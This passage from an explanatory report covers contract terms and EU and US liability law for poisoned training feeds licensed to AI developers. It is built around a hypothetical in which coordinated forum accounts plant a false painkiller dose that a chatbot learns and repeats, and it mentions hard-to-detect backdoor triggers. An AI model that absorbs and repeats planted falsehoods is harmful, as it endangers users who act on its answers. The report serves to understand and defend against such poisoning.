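| Promise | How the developer could check it | Closest public example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on deletions by a deadline | Compare the feed with the live site; delete test posts | No well-known example |
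| Report detected campaigns | Inspect the licensor's enforcement records | Ezel's notice of affected data |
| Supply moderation data | Check each field against later removals | Wikimedia Enterprise's revert scores |
| Allow audits | Appoint an independent auditor | No well-known example |
| Let the developer test deliveries | Apply agreed tests before use | Procedures that UNCITRAL notes in some industries |
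| Suspend the feed or credit fees | Check the dates and invoices | Service-level agreements at Wikimedia Enterprise |

A deadline for sending deletion notices is probably the most valuable of these promises. If a developer holds posts for a week before using them, a removal on day one doesn't help if the notice arrives on day ten. With the licensor's permission, the developer could test the deadline by publishing harmless posts, deleting them and timing the notices. If the notices for 300 randomly timed test deletions all arrived before the deadline, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such notices are late. But the platform's software may handle moderators' removals differently from users' own deletions, so the test should include both.

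A duty to notify the licensee of a detected campaign is harder to verify because only the licensor knows when it found one. If the duty starts when the licensor "becomes aware" of manipulation, the parties may dispute what it knew. A better trigger is an event in the licensor's records, such as banning 20 linked accounts in a week. The licensor would then have to send a list of those accounts' posts within a fixed time, including posts it had already delivered. UNCITRAL's draft has a bracketed duty to report serious data breaches, but a campaign of ordinary posts from ordinary accounts may not count as a breach.

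Wikimedia already supplies some moderation data, including a "Probability of Revert" with edits, according to an archived 2024 page, *Enterprise-grade APIs for Search Engines, LLMs, Deep Learning & more*. A developer can test such a score by checking which edits are later reverted. If the score is accurate, editors should revert about 800 of every 1,000 edits given an 80% probability. The score doesn't measure how many false edits the editors never noticed.

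NetLab UFRJ, a Brazilian research group, reports in *Reddit* that Reddit's public API has no flags for AI-generated content. The same search also returned different numbers of posts when the group changed the sorting order. Paying customers may get better data, but a developer's contract should list the fields the developer expects and explain how to confirm that a delivery is complete.

Acceptance tests work best for defects that can be detected on delivery. Before accepting a delivery, the developer can check that its signature is valid, that every record has an account label and that the share of duplicates is below an agreed limit. A live stream has no natural moment of delivery, so the parties would have to treat each hour or day as a batch. The contract should also allow the developer to bring a claim after a batch has passed these tests, because a backdoor could go unnoticed for months.

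Audits are expensive, but they can establish facts that the licensee can't learn from the feed, such as whether the licensor ran its searches and when it banned an account. An independent auditor could examine login records and keep them private by reporting only whether the licensor kept its promises. An audit can confirm that the licensor did what it agreed to do, but not that the feed is free of poison.

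Suspension is a simple and useful remedy. If the licensor reports a campaign, the developer stops training on the feed and stops paying until it receives a corrected delivery. Fee credits also spare the developer from having to prove what a hostile post did to a model. On a licence costing $60 million a year, a 10% credit against the $5 million monthly fee for late deletions would be $500,000. That is a small part of the cost of full retraining, but it could cover the computing cost of repeating a few monthly updates.

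Service credits can hurt the developer if the contract makes them its only remedy, since the developer may then lose the right to claim damages for the same failure. The credits also need to cover the feed's content. Service-level agreements usually promise that an interface will be available, and a feed can meet that promise while delivering hostile posts.

Licensors could publish these promises without revealing their prices. The RSL Technical Steering Committee has issued a standard that lets publishers state licensing and legal terms in machine-readable form. If platforms published their deletion deadlines in a similar way, developers could compare feeds before negotiating.

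The duties to report campaigns and pass on deletions should also continue after the licence ends. A platform might discover an old campaign six months later, when the developer no longer receives the feed but still runs a model trained on it.

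## Who pays when a compromised feed causes harm?

Someone who is hurt by following a poisoned model's answer has the best chance of getting compensation from the developer. The attacker is also liable but may be impossible to find, and the licensor has strong defences in the European Union and the United States. The developer will usually also bear its own retraining costs, minus whatever it can recover under the licence. Much of this is a prediction from related cases, because as of early December 2026 there seems to be no well-known court decision about a poisoned training feed.

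### A false dose

Suppose a health forum licenses its posts to a developer. In January 2027, forty accounts begin posting that people can safely take four times the labelled dose of a common painkiller, and the moderators don't notice. The developer trains a new chatbot on the feed and releases it in June. In September, a woman with back pain asks the chatbot how much of the painkiller she can take, with search switched off. It repeats the false dose, she follows it for a week, and her liver fails.

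The woman loses her health and her wages, and the developer has to withdraw the chatbot and retrain it. Courts treat these losses very differently because the law protects people from physical injury much more generously than companies from financial loss.

| | The woman's injury | The developer's retraining costs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Liable, if anyone can find them | Possibly liable, with the same difficulty |
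| Licensor | Probably not liable for training data in the EU; strong defences in the US | Liable mainly for what the contract promises |
| Developer | Probably liable in the EU; uncertain in the US | Bears whatever it can't recover |

### The attacker

Whoever ran the forty accounts deliberately spread a dangerous falsehood and would have little defence in court, but the woman has to find them first. A court can order the forum to hand over its login records, which may lead only to rented phone numbers in another country. Even if she finds the attacker, one person probably can't pay for a liver transplant and years of lost wages.

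Her chances are better if a company commissioned the campaign. A rival drug maker and its marketing firm would have assets, and they would probably have exchanged invoices that prove the arrangement. Some of the posts may come from people who believed the false dose, and a court would be much less likely to make them pay.

### Is a wrong answer a defective product in the EU?

The woman's best claim in Europe is under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer has to compensate people injured by its defective product even if it took every care. She would have to prove that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive counts software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product and treats the developer as the manufacturer.

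However, the directive also states that information is not a product, so its rules don't apply to the content of e-books or media files. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion under the previous law in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

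The developer would argue that its chatbot's answer is information too. The woman could reply that a newspaper only carries text that a person wrote, while the chatbot's software composes the answer, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction of the software. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, support her because under them a company that designs a product capable of unplanned behavior is still liable for the resulting harm. Her argument seems stronger, but courts have not yet applied the new directive to a chatbot.

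She also has to show that the chatbot lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A line under each answer warning that AI makes mistakes wouldn't settle this, because according to the directive's recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The developer might still argue that nobody expects a general chatbot to be right about medicine, but that would be hard to maintain if the developer had advertised it for health questions, since courts must consider how a product is presented.

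The developer can't avoid liability by blaming the attacker, because a manufacturer's liability for a defective product does not shrink when a third party helps to cause the damage. The directive's example is someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, which is close to poisoning. The developer also can't avoid liability by showing that the false posts arrived in an update after the release, as long as it controlled that update. But a court could reduce the woman's compensation if she was careless, for instance by ignoring the dose printed on the packet.

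A manufacturer also has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available. This defence would probably fail here, because testers could have asked the chatbot about common medicines and compared its answers with the labels. It would work better for a backdoor that produced the false dose only after an obscure trigger, since researchers can't yet reliably find unknown triggers. Patients would then have less legal protection against the attack that is harder to detect. EU countries may remove this defence for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it.

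A chatbot on the market before the December date mostly stays under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. A later update brings it under the new rules only if the update is a "substantial modification". Unless other safety rules set a threshold, the update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and must create or increase a hazard. A poisoned monthly update increases a hazard, but it isn't clear that the update changes the chatbot's performance in this sense.

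### Could the feed count as part of the product?

Under the European Union directive, an injured person can also claim compensation from the maker of a defective component. If the forum's feed is a component of the chatbot, the woman can sue the licensor.

Components include "related services", which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. One of the directive's examples is a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. Traffic data is information, so the rule that information isn't a product evidently doesn't protect everyone who supplies it. A forum feed is also digital and continuous, and the developer has agreed to receive it. That agreement matters because the directive covers only related services within the manufacturer's control, including outside services the manufacturer has approved.

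The navigation system can't report a new traffic jam once the data stops. A chatbot that searches the forum for today's posts would also lose that function, so a feed used for retrieval could well be a related service. A feed used for training is different, because if the forum had closed in July, the chatbot would still have given the same false dose in September. The woman could argue that monthly updating is itself a function that needs the feed, but the developer could update the chatbot from other sources.

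She could instead call the posts an ordinary component, because the definition covers any item integrated into a product, including raw materials and intangible items. The licensor would answer that training uses the posts to adjust the chatbot's weights slightly and doesn't build them in as parts. The licensor would also point to the exclusion for the content of digital files. The directive doesn't mention training data, so the question is open, but the licensor seems to have the stronger case.

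Even if the feed were a component, the licensor would have another defence, because a component maker isn't liable for a defect attributable to the design of the finished product. Here the developer chose to train a chatbot on anonymous medical advice without checking the doses.

If a court held both companies liable, the woman could claim the full amount from either, and whichever paid could seek a contribution from the other under national law. No clause in the licence could reduce what she receives.

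### Losses outside the directive

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property and the destruction of personal files. The woman's treatment and lost wages qualify because they follow from her injury. Purely financial losses are not covered, so a user fined after relying on a false tax deadline from poisoned posts would have no claim under these rules.

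The developer can't use the directive to recover its retraining costs, because only people, not companies, can claim under it, and it excludes damage to the defective product itself.

The EU withdrew a second law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, which might have filled some of these gaps by making fault-based claims easier to prove. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss what the withdrawal left uncovered, amid renewed calls for EU legislation. For now, people with financial losses have to rely on national law.

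The EU's AI Act deals with poisoning more directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning where appropriate. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with suppliers of its tools, services and components on the information and technical access the provider needs in order to comply. If Article 25 covers training feeds, which is unclear from its text, a developer could use it to ask for moderation records.

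An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk just because people ask it about painkillers, though one that qualifies as a medical device may be. The duties also haven't started, because an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act doesn't give the woman a right to compensation. But under the product liability directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the duties apply, a medical chatbot's developer that had ignored poisoning could have trouble defending itself against a claim.

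### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has held a company responsible for false statements by its AI. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it shows above search results, had wrongly linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich issued a preliminary injunction barring Google from repeating most of the claims. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

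According to PPC Land, the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements for three reasons. The summaries used their own words and structure. They also made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources, and the court gave this reason the most weight. Finally, the victims had nobody else to sue, since the linked websites had never made those claims.

Only the first reason clearly applies to the false dose. The dose did appear in a source, and the woman could in theory sue the people who posted it. The court also thought Google could have checked its summaries against the pages they cited, but a chatbot's answer would pass that check if the pages were poisoned.

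The ruling would also help her because the court rejected Google's argument that informed users know not to trust AI answers blindly. The court reasoned that readers may take a self-contained statement at face value. With search switched off, the woman saw no sources, so the answer looked even more like the developer's own statement.

A case about a publisher's reputation differs from one about a damaged liver. The court was also considering summaries of live search results, not the effects of training. Security Management reported that Google said it would appeal, so the decision may not stand.

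### A book or a chart?

The woman would face a harder and less predictable case in the United States, where most product liability law comes from state courts. The leading decision on dangerous information is the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book.

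The court ruled for the publisher. It treated the book's paper and print as a product, but not its ideas, because people might stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every honest mistake. It also held that publishers have no duty to check whether their books are accurate. The court cited earlier cases even closer to the false dose. In one, a nursing student was injured by a constipation remedy from a textbook and couldn't recover damages from the publisher. In another, a publisher wasn't liable for leaving a drug warning out of a reference book for doctors.

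However, courts had treated aviation charts as products. Quimbee's *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co* summarizes a 1981 case about a Bonanza Airlines plane that crashed near Las Vegas, killing everyone on board, while its crew was using a Jeppesen chart that showed how to approach the airport. Two years later, another federal appeals court held that mass-produced navigation charts were products, according to LexPlug's *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co*.

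The most useful chart case for the woman is *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985). Jeppesen argued that the mistake wasn't its own because it had accurately copied a faulty landing procedure from the US government. The court still allowed liability, because Jeppesen had turned the procedure into its own product. A developer that says its model merely learned a dose from a forum would be making much the same argument.

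In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software might also be like a compass when it fails to produce its intended result. On that reasoning, an app that calculates a dose from a patient's weight looks like a chart, while a chatbot that discusses pain relief in general looks more like a book. The woman's question falls in between, because she asked for one number and intended to act on it.

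Courts have started to treat chatbots as products in some cases. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a judge allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot developer to proceed. The judge allowed it for alleged defects in the app, not for the ideas the app expressed. The woman would therefore do better to base her claim on the developer's design, such as the lack of any check on medical doses, than on the false sentence itself.

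### Negligence and a stranger's crime

The woman could also claim that the developer was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is reasonable if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose the developer could compare every dose in the feed with official labels for $100,000 a year. If this would cut the annual chance of a $20 million disaster from 2% to 1%, it would save

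(0.02 − 0.01) × $20 million = $200,000.

The check would be worth twice its cost, so a developer that skipped it would look careless. But nobody knows the probability of a poisoning campaign, so lawyers on each side could choose estimates that favor their case.

The developer would argue that the attacker's crime caused the injury, not the developer's carelessness. American courts sometimes accept this argument, but usually not if the crime was a danger that the developer should have taken reasonable care to prevent. Carlini and colleagues described practical poisoning attacks in 2023, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned developers about them in 2025. A developer that trained on open forums in 2027 would therefore struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

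The forum knew about fake posts too, but *Winter* suggests that it had no duty to check them. That decision concerned a book publisher, so it doesn't settle what a company owes the public when it sells structured data for machines to use.

### What protects the licensor in the US

A forum has a second, stronger defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of what its users write. If the woman sued the forum over the false posts, she would be asking the court to do that. Selling the posts in bulk probably doesn't remove the protection, because the forum still didn't write them. Section 230 would not normally cover the forum's own promises, such as a promise to tell the developer about deletions within a day.

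A developer has a weaker defense under Section 230 when its chatbot composes new sentences than when it quotes a post word for word. Congress may also change the law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft bill that would alter Section 230 and require AI developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm.

Older cases about financial news also favour data suppliers. In the 1920s case *Jaillet v. Cashman*, a man sold shares after a stock ticker misreported a Supreme Court ruling on taxes. New York courts held that the ticker company owed him no duty, since he was one of an unlimited number of people who might see its reports. In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), another New York court ruled similarly against a paying subscriber to a computerised news service, comparing the subscriber to a newspaper buyer. In *Winter*,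 the Ninth Circuit cited two more rulings in which investors couldn't recover from Standard & Poor's or the *Wall Street Journal* for inaccurate financial information.

These cases concerned honest mistakes that cost people money. A court might be more sympathetic to someone whose liver failed. The cases are a better guide to how a court would treat the developer's retraining costs, which are also purely financial.

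American courts generally don't allow a negligence claim for financial loss without injury or damage to other property. They expect businesses to deal with such losses in their contracts. The developer would therefore have to show that the forum broke a promise in the licence, and its compensation might be capped. Fraud is one exception, so if the forum knew about the forty accounts and told the developer it had found no campaigns, the developer could have a claim outside the contract.

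### Proving that a post caused the answer

If the woman sues the developer in Europe, she needs to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect injured her. A saved copy of the conversation and her medical records would be good evidence. She doesn't have to prove where the false dose came from. The source matters more if she sues the attacker or the forum, or if the developer tries to recover its costs.

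Even her simpler claim can be hard to prove. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies disclose too little about testing and safety measures for others to establish liability. The EU's new directive reduces this problem. If she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective, though the developer can try to prove otherwise. If proof is still excessively difficult, perhaps because she would have to explain how an AI system works internally, she only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

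To connect the posts to the answer, an investigator has to estimate what the chatbot would have said without them. Suppose the developer trains a second copy without the forty accounts' posts and asks both copies about the painkiller many times. The share of the poisoned chatbot's wrong answers that the posts caused is

(poisoned error rate − clean error rate) ÷ poisoned error rate.

If the poisoned copy of the chatbot gives a dangerous dose 4 times in 1,000 and the clean copy does so once, the share of the poisoned copy's dangerous answers attributable to the posts is (4 − 1) ÷ 4, or 75%. A court that requires a probability above 50% could conclude that the posts probably caused the answer the woman saw. If the clean copy gives a dangerous dose 3 times in 1,000, the share is only 25% and her claim fails, even though the posts made the chatbot more dangerous. American courts have used similar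 calculations in cases about drugs and chemicals.

She can strengthen her case by counting only answers that give the exact false dose. A clean chatbot might sometimes get a dose wrong, but it would rarely give the same wrong number as the forty accounts.

Only the developer can easily run this comparison. It may be cheap if the posts arrived in a small monthly update, but it could cost tens of millions of dollars if they were in the main pretraining data. Cheaper methods of tracing an answer, such as the search that Li and colleagues tested, aren't reliable enough to replace it.

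Proving that one post caused the chatbot's answer may be impossible. Suppose 250 false posts are enough to change the chatbot and 300 got through. Removing any single post would have made no difference, so no single post meets the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without it. This doesn't help an attacker who wrote all 300. But if two forums had each delivered 300, each could say the other's posts would have done the damage anyway. American courts usually reject that defense when each cause would have been enough on its own.

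Courts have also divided liability when nobody could identify the exact source. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman injured before birth by a drug her mother took couldn't tell which company had made it. California's Supreme Court allowed her to claim from several makers in proportion to their market shares. A court could similarly divide a loss by how many hostile posts came through each feed, if the developer's delivery records include those counts. It would also have to decide how to treat copies of the same posts that the developer had collected through a crawl.

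### Insurers may not pay

Large AI developers can probably pay for one injury themselves. A small forum might depend on insurance, and insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injuries and property damage that arise from generative AI. A forum that doesn't run a chatbot could still lose cover under this wording, because its insurer could argue that the woman's injury arose from one.

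Cyber insurance may not help much with the retraining costs. Many policies pay to restore data after someone breaks into a company's systems, but the forty accounts posted like any other member and didn't break in. Some insurers now sell separate policies for AI failures, and a developer should check whether these cover false posts from a licensed source.

It isn't clear how insurers will respond to the EU's stricter rules. The directive requires the European Commission to report by December 2030 on how the rules are working, including whether product liability insurance is available.

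### Proposals in Congress

Several American proposals, none of them law in early December 2026, would place more of the loss on developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would fit the case of an agent that deletes a stranger's files. It may not help the woman, because she was using the chatbot herself and it only answered her question. Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect for 18 months.

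Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that a draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, is closer to the woman's case. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary describes claims against developers for defective design and failure to warn. The bill would also cancel unreasonable limits on liability in contracts between developers and the businesses that use their AI. The summary doesn't mention contracts with data suppliers, so a liability cap in the forum's licence might survive.

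### Should the developer bear the whole loss?

Developers have the most control over what their models do. The developer in this case chose to train on the forum, and decided how much weight to give it and whether to test the chatbot on medicines. The developer also earns money from the chatbot and is easy for an injured person to identify. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, makes a similar argument in a model bill for American states. The group says developers are best placed to prevent harm because they have "functionally exclusive access" to training data and control mechanisms.

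That isn't quite true of a licensed feed. The forum, unlike the developer, has login records that could link the forty accounts. If the developer always pays, the forum has little reason to search those records.

The figures from the negligence example show how different rules could affect the forum. Suppose the forum, too, could halve a 2% annual chance of a $20 million disaster by spending $100,000 on a search for linked accounts. The search would reduce the average annual loss by $200,000, which is more than it costs, so somebody should pay for it.

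| Rule | Forum's expected saving from the search | Does the search pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer bears the whole loss | $0 | No |
| Forum always bears a quarter | $50,000 | No |
| Forum bears the whole loss, but only if it skipped the search | $400,000 | Yes |

In the last row, a forum that skips the search has a 2% chance each year of paying $20 million, or $400,000 a year on average, while one that does the search pays nothing even if a campaign gets through.

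Making the forum liable for every false post would go too far. The forum would probably ban discussion of medicines or stop licensing its data, and patients would lose useful conversations to prevent a rare attack. The judges in *Winter* had the same worry about authors. A volunteer-run site would be even worse off, because it might have no licence fees to pay damages from.

The fairest arrangement is for the woman to claim from the developer, and for the developer to claim from the forum only if the forum skipped a check it had agreed to do. She wouldn't have to work out how the two companies share responsibility while recovering from a transplant, and the forum could limit its risk by doing the agreed checks.

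Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would cancel contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's losses, presumably to stop powerful developers from pushing their liability onto smaller businesses. But if courts applied the rule to data licences, it could also stop a developer that had paid for an injury from recovering the money from a forum that had broken its promise.

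A more immediate problem is proving that the posts came through the feed. If the developer could do so in only one case in five, the forum's expected cost of skipping the search would fall from $400,000 to $80,000. That is less than the search costs, so the forum would again have a financial reason to skip it. A fee credit for each missed search would avoid this because it wouldn't depend on tracing the posts.
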